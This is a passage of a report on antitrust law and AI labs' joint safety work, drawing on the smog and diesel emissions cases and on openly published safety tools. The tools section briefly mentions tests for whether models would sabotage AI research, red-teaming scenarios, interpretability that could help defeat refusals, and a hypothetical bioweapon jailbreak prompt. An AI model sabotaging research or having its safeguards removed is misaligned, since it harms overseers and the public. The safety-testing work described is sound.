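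Time also reported the government's allegation that the carmakers had claimed exhaust controls were "technologically impossible" for 1966 models. California required them on those models anyway, and the carmakers fitted them. One company can honestly misjudge what it can build, but when several rivals meet and then give a regulator the same wrong answer, it looks more like coordination. They may still have relied on the same mistaken data.

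Nobody proved the conspiracy at trial. A grand jury investigated for 18 months and returned no indictment. A Justice Department memo had recommended criminal prosecution, according to a list of documents in Care for Crash Victims' *1970s pollution control efforts*, but the department brought a civil case and settled it after eight months of negotiation. States and cities wanted the companies to admit liability because an admission would have helped the states and cities win damages. The companies refused, and in October 1969 the court approved the settlement without an admission. The case is therefore better evidence of what enforcers objected to than of what a court would find illegal.

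### Two versions of the decree

The 1969 settlement was a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. It barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a joint position to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to the court's 1981 order in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association*. Such a ban prevents collusion but can also stop engineers from solving a problem together.

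In 1981 the Justice Department agreed to let the restrictions lapse. The court set that agreement aside because the department had not explained the change or asked for public comment. The decree that followed, the court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), was more precise:

- The companies could not conspire to limit the development, manufacture, installation or sale of pollution controls.
- They could not agree to delay installation or restrict each company's choice of installation date.
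- They could not agree to stop individual companies from filing their own statements with regulators, although they could file joint ones.
- They could do joint research and development that was otherwise lawful.
- They had to give the Justice Department a copy of certain agreements, including any that restricted publicity about research or cross-licensed future patents.
- They had to license older patents from the 1955 pool free of royalties to anyone who asked.

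These terms, which expired after five years, allowed carmakers to develop pollution controls together as long as each remained free to decide when to install them. A similar rule would let AI labs build a deception detector together but not agree on when each would put it into a product.

The 1982 judgment also required the trade association to give the Environmental Protection Agency technical reports that the companies had prepared or exchanged in the two years before the October 1969 decree. The list of reports shows how close the joint work had come to the companies' products. One panel studied ways to measure nitric oxide, work much like the shared crash-warning tests that carmakers later developed through CAMP. Another received presentations in December 1968 on the emission controls that American Motors, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors planned for their 1970 models. The titles do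 not prove misconduct, and the companies may have been working out how to meet new standards, but an AI lab's lawyer would want to know why a research panel needed each company's plans for its next product.

### Why the private suits failed

More than 20 states, along with cities and individuals, brought their own cases. Some wanted the carmakers to fit pollution controls to cars already on the road. In the 1973 ruling, the judge assumed that the companies had agreed to delay installing the controls, but still refused to order retrofits. He reasoned that antitrust remedies restore competition, whereas the plaintiffs wanted cleaner air. Competition had already returned, and the plaintiffs said the companies were "competing like crazy". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ended the litigation in the companies' favour in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

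Antitrust law may therefore do little for the people most affected when competitors delay a safety measure. Suppose two AI labs agree to postpone a safeguard against cyberattacks, and criminals then use one of their models to shut down a hospital. The hospital's strongest claim would probably be for negligence. A customer who paid for a less secure model would have a more conventional antitrust complaint, because the agreement reduced the quality of the labs' product.

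### The diesel emissions case

The EU's diesel case is the closest official statement of where joint technical work ends and an agreement not to compete begins. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen Group met regularly to develop systems that remove nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. These systems can cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 90%. The meetings helped the companies meet the minimum standard set by EU law, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Uncharted legal territory* (2021).

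The problem was what else the companies settled there. Between 25 June 2009 and 1 October 2014, they agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption. These sound like minor engineering details, but together they limit how much a car can clean its exhaust:

$$\text{average AdBlue use}\leq\frac{\text{tank size}}{\text{distance between refills}}$$

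If the companies agree on a 16-litre tank and a range of 16,000 kilometres, a car can use no more than 1 litre per 1,000 kilometres. A car that used 1.5 litres to make its exhaust cleaner would run out after about 10,700 kilometres, so its maker would have to fit a bigger tank or ask drivers to refill sooner. If every company keeps to the agreed figures, none has to worry that a rival will advertise a cleaner car.

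On 8 July 2021 the European Commission decided that this illegally limited technical development. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, according to Autocar's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech*. The Commission said the companies had "removed the uncertainty about their future market conduct" on cleaning emissions beyond the legal minimum (DieselNet). Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, described the case as legitimate technical cooperation gone wrong (Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission*).

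### What the Commission accepted

The European Commission told the carmakers that its decision covered only the conduct it described, and addressed their other work on these systems separately. The examples it published of cooperation that raised no concerns were:

- standardising the filler neck, the opening through which drivers add AdBlue
- discussing quality standards for AdBlue
- jointly developing a software platform that controls the AdBlue dose

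A standard filler neck lets drivers use any pump, and a quality standard protects every company's equipment from bad fluid. The software is the most interesting example for AI labs because it is part of the product and affects how clean a car is. The Commission apparently saw no problem with the companies building it together, which would make sense if each company could still choose how much AdBlue its cars used.

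By the same reasoning, AI labs could jointly build software that runs safety tests, but they should not agree on how many tests each will run, because that could limit safety itself. Suppose the law requires 30 days of testing before a release, and three labs agree not to test for longer because a lab that did would make the others look careless. Even if they discussed only safety, their customers lose the chance to choose a lab that tests for 60 days.

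Hua and Belfield (2021), who examined 14 forms of cooperation between AI companies under EU law, call responsible development "an essential competitive parameter". If they are right, labs that cap their safety efforts are in much the same position as the diesel carmakers. EU law can apply to foreign companies with customers in the EU, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Hua and Belfield still think carefully structured cooperation should not raise serious concerns.

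### How the Commission proved it

According to the law firm Ashurst, the Commission classified the agreement as a restriction "by object", meaning conduct harmful enough by nature that an enforcer does not have to prove its effects. The Commission therefore did not need to calculate how much cleaner the cars would have been without the agreement.

The Commission fined BMW even though, according to BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, the company had consistently built tanks well above the agreed sizes and the Commission recognised this. A lab would be in a similar position if it agreed to limit its testing and then secretly tested for longer. It would have kept some independence, but it would also know that its rivals expected less competition.

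The Commission's evidence came partly from the companies. Daimler escaped a fine under the leniency programme, which rewards members of a cartel for reporting it, and Volkswagen got a reduction for evidence it provided. BMW and Volkswagen also each received a 10% reduction for admitting liability. The case therefore ended in a settlement, so the Commission did not have to defend its theory against companies that disputed their liability.

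The Commission also investigated particle filters for petrol cars but dropped that part of the case for lack of evidence. The same companies had taken part in both sets of discussions, so a history of meetings was not enough to prove a violation. BMW said the Commission had dropped most of its original charges.

The European Commission's decision against the car manufacturers was the first EU cartel decision based only on limiting technical development, without any allegation about prices or dividing markets. The Commission reduced the fines because its theory was new, according to Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*. AI labs could not count on the same reduction, since the theory is no longer new. The EU treaty explicitly mentions limits on technical development, whereas the Sherman Act refers only to restraints of trade.

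### Why a safety motive is not a defence

The main US authority on safety as a defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding in the name of public safety, a plausible concern because an engineer who wins a contract by bidding too low may cut corners on a bridge.

The Supreme Court rejected the argument without deciding whether the danger was real. It called the defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead). Congress had decided that competition produces better results, including better quality, and a court could not make an exception because competition seemed dangerous in one industry. Two labs that agree to slow down because rivalry makes them careless are making nearly the same argument as the engineers.

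The decision still allows companies to show that an agreement improves competition. A shared hacking test could give buyers a reliable way to compare models, and a joint project could produce a detector that neither lab would have built alone. The Supreme Court accepted that ethical rules can promote competition, for instance by stopping professionals from misleading customers. In each case, safety matters because it helps customers get something better, and the partners continue to compete.

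A coordinated pause is harder to defend in this way. The labs could argue that customers will get a safer model, but if customers want one, a lab could delay its own release and advertise the extra testing. The labs' best reply is that much of the danger falls on people who are not customers, so the market does not reward caution enough. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause for this reason. But because the benefit goes to outsiders, the pause is hard to justify as good for competition.

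Courts also have reason to be suspicious when competitors appeal to safety. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), producers of steel pipes for electrical wiring feared competition from plastic pipes, so they packed a fire-safety association's meeting with people who would vote against allowing plastic. The producers had raised safety concerns about plastic, but the Supreme Court refused to exempt their conduct from antitrust law merely because they were influencing a safety standard.

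### Signs that research has become a cover

Companies rarely write down an agreement to stop competing, so enforcers often have to infer one. In the US, similar behaviour alone is not enough to prove an agreement, so they look for other facts that make one more likely.

| Evidence | Why it looks suspicious | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Talk of launch dates | A lab can relax if it knows its rival will not release a model soon | Testers need a deadline |
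| Parallel delays | The labs may be keeping a promise to wait | Both found the same flaw |
| Work outside the project's charter | The stated purpose may no longer describe the real one | A test uncovered an unexpected problem |
| Product staff at research meetings | They can act on a rival's plans | A small lab has nobody else with the expertise |
| Results withheld from the public | No partner can gain an advantage by using them first | Publication would help criminals |
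| Abandoned independent research | The partners may have agreed not to compete | The joint method worked better |

The smog case contained several of these signs, including withheld results, alleged delays and presentations about future products. In the diesel case, discussions between engineers about tanks were enough to prove a violation, even though no sales managers took part and no one discussed prices. A lab therefore can't assume a meeting is safe just because only technical people attend.

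Parallel delays are easy to mistake for an agreement because labs can respond separately to the same news. If each of three labs independently had a 20% chance of delaying a release in any given quarter, all three would delay in the same quarter only 0.8% of the time, so a shared delay can look coordinated. But if researchers had just published an attack that works on every major model, all three would probably delay without speaking to each other. An investigator needs to find out what each lab knew and when it decided to wait. A dated internal memo about the attack would help a lab more than a statement written after the investigation began.

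The order of events also matters when a lab abandons its own research. If Lab A closes its detector project after tests show that the joint detector catches twice as many failures, that looks like a sensible use of money. But if Lab A closes it the day after Lab B promises to close its own, before anyone has tested the joint detector, the labs have probably made a deal. Customers would then have lost two competing attempts, even if the joint detector turned out to be excellent.

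In AI safety, withholding results is the most ambiguous sign that a joint venture crossed the line. Publishing a new way to make a model design a weapon could be reckless, whereas the carmakers had no obvious public-safety reason to keep a pollution control secret. The labs can reduce the ambiguity by withholding only the dangerous details and letting each partner use the results to protect its own customers. A rule that no partner may use a safeguard until all of them agree would be much closer to the smog agreement.

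The features that make a pause agreement effective also make it easier to prove. Felstead points out that labs would need firm commitments, notices to one another, ways to verify compliance and consequences for cheating. Each would leave a record of what the labs had agreed. A vague agreement would be harder to prove, but the labs would have less reason to trust their competitors to keep to it.

### Do research ventures help companies collude?

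Economists have looked for evidence of collusion across many ventures at once. Tomaso Duso, Lars-Hendrik Röller and Jo Seldeslachts, in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, used the notices that US research ventures file under the National Cooperative Research Act. They could not observe secret agreements, so they studied changes in the partners' market shares.

A fall in the partners' combined market share after they join a venture is a possible sign of collusion. Suppose the partners hold 60% of a market. If the research cuts their costs, they can lower prices and win customers, so their share might rise to 64%. If they use the venture to collude, they will raise prices or produce less, and some customers will go to other companies, so their share might fall to 55%.

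The economists found this pattern where direct competitors belonged to large networks of overlapping ventures. Ventures between companies that did not compete seemed to make those companies more efficient. The study adjusted for how companies choose which ventures to join, since a company that is already losing customers may be more eager to find partners. Even so, a falling market share cannot prove collusion in a particular venture, because the research may have failed or an outsider may have launched a better product.

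In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, Michelle Sovinsky and Eric Helland tested whether companies used research ventures to collude. In 1993 the Justice Department made its leniency programme more generous, which gave colluding companies more reason to fear that a partner would confess. Because the change did not affect the value of joint research, it should not have affected decisions to join ventures if companies joined only for the research. The economists found that it did affect those decisions, and concluded that the results were consistent with some ventures helping companies collude.

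The finding about overlapping ventures is the most relevant to AI labs. The same few companies may meet through the Frontier Model Forum, test each other's models and write standards together. Each project can be harmless, but repeated contact makes it easier for companies to learn a rival's plans and to punish a rival that breaks an understanding. However, the market-share test would be hard to apply to the leading AI labs because they gain and lose customers quickly as new models come out.

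### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The first lawsuit to test some of these ideas on AI labs was filed on 18 September 2026, when four consumers brought a class action in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They do not claim that sharing safety research is illegal in itself. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

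The complaint relies on executives' public statements. It treats Dario Amodei's September essay calling for restraint as an offer and the other companies' responses as acceptance, and alleges that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It cites no internal documents, meeting minutes or confidential witnesses. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California.

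The plaintiffs also rely on the order of events. Amodei wrote that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed the joint safety work. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

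An agreement can be illegal even if the companies make it in public. But the evidence described so far is thin. Executives may have supported Amodei's essay because they agreed with it or wanted to influence the government. Lehane confirmed contact about safety, but not a promise to release models later. Lehane also did not mention SpaceXAI, so the case against that company seems to depend even more on public statements.

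The alleged agreement is also vague. The diesel carmakers agreed on tank sizes and distances, and the smog suit concerned particular devices and model years, but "pacing the frontier" does not specify which models the labs would delay or for how long. A court may doubt that four competitors could rely on a promise with so little detail. The plaintiffs could answer that even a general understanding reduces the pressure on each company to move quickly.

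The request for a waiver is also ambiguous, since a company might ask for one because it has broken the law or because its lawyers want to avoid breaking it. If courts treated such requests as strong evidence of guilt, companies would have less reason to ask the government before cooperating. US law also generally protects companies that jointly lobby for new rules, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to such lobbying, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

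The companies could also argue that subscribers lost nothing. The plaintiffs would have to estimate how much better the models would have been without the alleged agreement. If it delayed an improvement worth $2 a month by three months, each subscriber would have lost $6. Tripling that to $18 means a class of 10 million subscribers could recover $180 million. But the value of the improvement and the length of the delay would be hard to establish. Still, the plaintiffs are customers complaining about the product they bought, unlike the states in the smog cases, which wanted cleaner air.

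Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not claim in their complaint that the companies invented their safety concerns. They may not need to if they can prove an agreement to limit output, because under *Professional Engineers* a sincere belief that competition is dangerous is not a defence. The companies would probably argue that the court should apply the rule of reason and that their joint work benefits customers, for example through more reliable models.

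No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026. If the case survives an early request to dismiss it, the plaintiffs may be able to obtain the companies' internal records, including any notes from the joint safety work. Even records of lawful research could then become evidence about whether the labs also discussed slowing down.

Enforcers have said little to settle these questions. US officials have expressed doubts about the companies' request for an exemption, and the FTC and the Justice Department are still considering new guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead reports that several submissions to the agencies' inquiry asked for protection for joint safety work. US, EU and UK enforcers do not appear to have commented publicly on the lawsuit.

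### From acceptable to unlawful

None of the cases below produced a ruling on AI research, and two ended in settlements, so the middle of the list is the least certain.

| Conduct by AI labs | Likely position | Closest authority |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone to delay a model | Clearly acceptable | The Sherman Act's ban on restraints requires an agreement |
| Jointly asking the government for safety rules | Acceptable | The 1982 smog judgment allowed joint statements to regulators |
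| Adopting a common form for incident reports | Acceptable | The Commission accepted a standard filler neck |
| Building a safety test together, with each lab free to choose how to use it | Usually acceptable | The smog judgment allowed joint research, and the Commission accepted joint dosing software |
| Sharing patents on safety methods | Usually acceptable | The 1973 smog ruling found nothing illegal in the cross-licence itself |
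| Keeping joint results secret unless every partner agrees to publish | Needs a specific reason, such as preventing misuse | The smog judgment required companies to report limits on publicity |
| Telling each other how much safety testing their next models will get | High risk | Exchanges about future products were part of the diesel infringement |
| Agreeing to pause development until a danger has passed | High risk, possibly illegal per se | *Professional Engineers* weakens the safety defence, and *Buist* may test a related claim |
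| Agreeing not to install a safeguard before a certain date | Almost certainly unlawful | The smog judgment banned agreements to delay installation |
| Agreeing to do no more for safety than the law requires | Clearly unlawful in the EU, and probably in the US | The diesel decision |
| Agreeing not to compete on price so that each lab can afford more safety work | Clearly unlawful | *Professional Engineers* |

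## Publishing safety tools openly instead of sharing them in a venture

Lab A could avoid most of the legal difficulty of a joint detector by building one alone and putting it online. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, and Lab A would not have entered into one. Every competitor, customer and regulator could download the detector on the same day, so no private group would get a head start.

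The U.S. Supreme Court explained the legal distinction in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984). A jury had found that a steel company conspired with its subsidiary against a new competitor. The Court reversed because Section 1 does not cover "wholly unilateral" conduct, and a company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as a single actor. Google can therefore plan a release with Google DeepMind, which it owns.

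Section 2 of the Act covers companies acting alone, but only when their conduct threatens actual monopolisation. A start-up that sells content filters might complain that a free one from a large lab has ruined its business. The start-up would have trouble showing a threat of monopoly if the lab's licence lets anyone copy the filter and sell an improved version.

Several labs can also release similar tools in the same month. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone does not suggest an agreement, according to the Federalist Society's summary.

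### When publishing still creates legal risk

Labs that plan their releases together have made an agreement, even if everyone can use the results. If Lab A promises to publish a deception detector, Lab B promises to publish a jailbreak filter, and each promises not to build the other's tool, they have divided the research between them. If they also promise never to charge for safety tools, a court could treat that as fixing the price at zero.

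A company can also face charges for proposing a deal to a competitor in a public statement. Valassis, which published advertising inserts for newspapers, was in a price war with its only rival, News America. During a call with analysts, Valassis offered to stop competing for News America's customers if News America did the same. It also proposed restoring the old price of $6.00 per page per thousand booklets, according to the FTC. The FTC charged Valassis under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which can apply even when competitors have not reached an agreement. Valassis settled in 2006 and accepted an order that bars it from inviting competitors to collude.

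Crowell & Moring's *Solicitations to Collude Are the Worst Type of Invitation* notes that the FTC had used Section 5 against private invitations to collude, and extended it to public ones in its cases against Valassis and U-Haul. Customers cannot sue under Section 5, so a lab that makes an offer no one accepts does not face triple damages under that law.

A lab that writes "here is our detector, and this is how we use it" has not proposed anything to its rivals. If it adds "we will hold back any model that scores above 20, as long as our competitors do", it comes close to what Valassis did. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* make a similar argument about executives' public statements, but they also allege that the other companies accepted the offer.

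Enforcers may get better at finding such statements. *Public Communication and Collusion* (Duso, Harrington and colleagues, 2025) used software to search more than 300,000 earnings-call transcripts for expressions associated with collusion. Enforcers could probably search AI companies' blog posts the same way.

### Tools that developers have published

The UK AI Security Institute published Inspect, a toolkit for running and scoring tests of AI models, in May 2024. Its MIT licence allows almost any use, including commercial use, and Interoperable Europe describes the licence as part of the institute's commitment to transparency. More than 240 people have contributed to the main code, and a companion collection has over 200 ready-made tests, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried Inspect for three months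 and then dropped its own system, saying Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built a testing platform on Inspect.

Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing the safety of AI models, in October 2025. In each test, one AI model acts out a situation with the model being tested, for instance by posing as a user who wants help with a crime, and another model scores the transcript for bad behaviour. In the first trial, Anthropic tested 14 leading models using 111 starting instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more scenarios in January.

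Anthropic has used Petri on every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. With the third version, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that other companies would see the results as neutral. Publishing the tool might not have been enough, since a lab may not trust a test that its competitor can change. But if several labs use Meridian to decide together what the test should measure, they will face the same questions as members of any other standards group.

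OpenAI released two safety classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard, on 29 October 2025. Websites write their own rules, such as a ban on fake product reviews, and the models check posts against them and explain the result. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says the company developed the models with help from ROOST, a group that promotes open online-safety tools. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the models for any purpose, whereas some AI model licences restrict how people use them.

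OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page lists 5,595 downloads of the larger classifier in one month of mid-2026. Download counts are a poor measure of use because one company could download the model once and check millions of posts with it, while someone else who downloads it might never run it.

### How an open tool became a joint project

On 29 May 2025 Anthropic published software that traces some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Researchers used it on the phrase "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model appeared to go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas step, the model answered Albany, the capital of New York, and when they added California, it answered Sacramento. These results support the traced explanation but do not prove it.

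Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits Google DeepMind's earlier Gemma Scope project for the transcoders that Anthropic used on Google's Gemma models. A transcoder is a small network that translates a model's internal activity into concepts people may recognise. Anthropic could build on a competitor's research because Google DeepMind had published it.

*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes the next stage, a joint project between Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research. Four teams divided the work of building and testing eleven kinds of transcoder. Dividing work requires an agreement, so Section 1 could apply to this stage even though Anthropic had published the original software on its own. The project was probably lawful, since the partners published their findings and nothing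 suggests that they promised to stop other research.

A lab may also work with a competitor before it publishes. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* mentions that Anthropic had already used Petri in a collaboration with OpenAI.

### Who gains from an open tool

If a safety tool also improves capabilities, the partners in a closed venture benefit first. Publishing the tool removes that advantage but extends the benefit to every developer, including those with weaker safeguards.

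Inspect could help with product development as well as safety. According to the AI Security Institute's *Inspect* site, it has built-in support for prompting, tool use and grading by another model, and other software can add new elicitation methods. Its companion collection includes most of the benchmarks that leading developers commonly report. A company could use these tools to find the best prompts for a coding assistant. OpenAI's classifiers can also label content for reasons unrelated to safety, so a developer could use them to sort its training data.

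Open safety tools are available to everyone but do not benefit everyone equally. OpenAI says safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its launches, and a small company might not be able to afford that much computing. A large developer with careless safety practices could afford it and use the classifiers only to improve its product.

Some tools might also help people remove safeguards. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. It lets researchers examine concepts inside the Gemma 3 models, and *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025) lists refusals among the behaviours they can study. Understanding how a model refuses may make it easier to stop it refusing. The added danger is probably small for Gemma, because anyone can already download the models and train them not to refuse.

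A developer cannot take back a published tool. ROOST presents this as a benefit, calling the OpenAI classifiers a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". A company that depends on a free filter has good reason to want that assurance. But if a tool improves capabilities far more than its publisher expected, the publisher can only stop releasing new versions. Partners in a venture can at least limit who receives the original.

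Developers have reduced this risk by keeping some of their work private. Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope 2 for its open models, not for Gemini, its main commercial model. OpenAI published a version of its internal Safety Reasoner but kept the original private. The published version may be nearly as accurate, since the two performed about equally well on one older content moderation test and the internal version did only slightly better on another.

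### Deciding what to publish

By March 2023 Anthropic had described how it decides whether to publish interpretability research. It weighed the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, treated no research area as automatically safe to publish, and formally reviewed difficult cases. It declined to say what it considered safe because it thought a detailed discussion would be irresponsible. That is a reasonable concern, but outsiders can't tell how often the review has stopped a release or whether its judgements have been good.

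Case-by-case review makes sense because two results from the same field can pose very different risks. But reviewers have to predict how much a safety result will advance capabilities, which would have been very hard for the induction heads paper.

Bucknall and colleagues describe how, in the early 1960s, the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. An AI lab could similarly ask whether it can explain a safeguard without explaining how to build a more capable model. A form for reporting incidents would easily pass this test, but a new method of training from human feedback probably would not.

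Commercial priorities may also affect the decision to publish. The Google DeepMind team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given lower priority to fundamental research on some of the tools it was releasing. A lab gives up less by publishing work it no longer expects to be central to its research, though outsiders may then have to maintain it.

Independent decisions create another problem, which economists and philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies it to founders who release a dangerous AI system because they sincerely believe it is safe. It also applies to publishing. If five labs make the same dangerous discovery, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 41%.

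The labs could reduce that risk by reviewing one another's publications, but that would require an agreement. If each had a veto, the arrangement would resemble the US carmakers' alleged agreement not to publish pollution research without unanimous consent. An outside reviewer whose advice each lab could ignore would create less legal risk but would also be less able to prevent a mistake.

### What publishing cannot replace

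If Lab A publishes a test, Lab B still has to run it on its own unreleased models or give outsiders access to them. Even with released models, outsiders may lack important details. For example, an add-on for Petri makes tests more realistic by using a model's actual hidden instructions and surrounding software, and a developer may not want to publish either.

Confidential incidents are also hard to publish. If an AI agent leaks a bank's customer records, the lab that built it may need to warn other developers before the bank has repaired its systems. A public report could expose the bank or show criminals how to repeat the attack. The lab could publish a general warning later, but by then another lab's model might have made the same mistake.

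Researchers still need their own computers to run published software. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total to produce Gemma Scope 2. It gave away the finished tools, so other researchers don't have to repeat that work, but anyone who wants an equivalent set for a different large model needs substantial computing power. A venture could pool its members' resources to build one.

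Some methods are too dangerous to publish. If a lab finds a prompt that makes several companies' models give instructions for a biological weapon, the other companies need the prompt to fix their models. Sharing it privately with a few security staff is much safer than posting it online.

### Comparing open release with a closed venture

| | One lab publishes openly | Rivals share within a venture |
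|---|---|---|
| Legal exposure | Low, unless the labs planned the release together or used it to propose a deal | Higher, because there is an agreement, though courts usually apply the rule of reason |
| Capability spillover | Reaches every developer and is hard to reverse | Reaches the partners first and may give them an advantage |
| Speed | No contract to negotiate, but outsiders may need help using the tool | Slow to set up, but researchers can then work together directly |
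| Incentive to invest | One lab pays, and its rivals benefit for free | Partners split the cost and can exclude those who do not pay |

The circuit-tracing project shows that the faster route can combine open publication with sharing in a venture. The five organisations reported their joint results on 6 August 2025, ten weeks after Anthropic published the software. Lin thinks a single team would have found it burdensome to cover so many designs and would surely have taken longer. But the speed did not come from publication alone, because Anthropic's staff also spent a lot of time helping others use the software correctly.

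The main economic weakness of open release is that it reduces the incentive to invest in safety tools. Trout argues that competition leads to too little exploratory safety research because the research has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to other companies. Suppose a detector costs $10 million to build and is worth $4 million to each of five labs. The total benefit is $20 million, but no lab would build the detector alone for its own use. If all five split the cost equally, each pays $2 million and gains a net $2 million.

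But if the labs plan to publish the detector, each would rather let the others pay. Three labs could still build it for about $3.3 million each, but two would have to pay $5 million each for something worth $4 million, so the project would fail if three of the five stayed out. A closed venture can solve this by excluding labs that do not contribute, but those labs' customers would not get the safety benefit.

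Trout would prefer that AI developers be required to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own together, which would also pay for safety research. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the point about incentives does not depend on insurance. Public grants could also pay for the research.

Labs sometimes have reasons to help their rivals for free. Outside researchers may improve a published tool, as they have with Inspect, and a lab may gain influence if its test becomes the standard one. Trout also compares AI with nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US plant operators realised that they were "hostages of each other", because one operator's accident could turn the public against all of them. An AI lab that fears a similar backlash may benefit when a competitor uses its detector.

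This reasoning works best for tools that do little to improve a product. If the detector also makes coding assistants much better, publishing it would give Lab A's customers a reason to switch to a competitor, so Lab A would probably keep it private or license it. A government has less to lose by publishing a dual-use tool, because it does not compete for those customers, but it still has to consider which developers will use the tool and for what.
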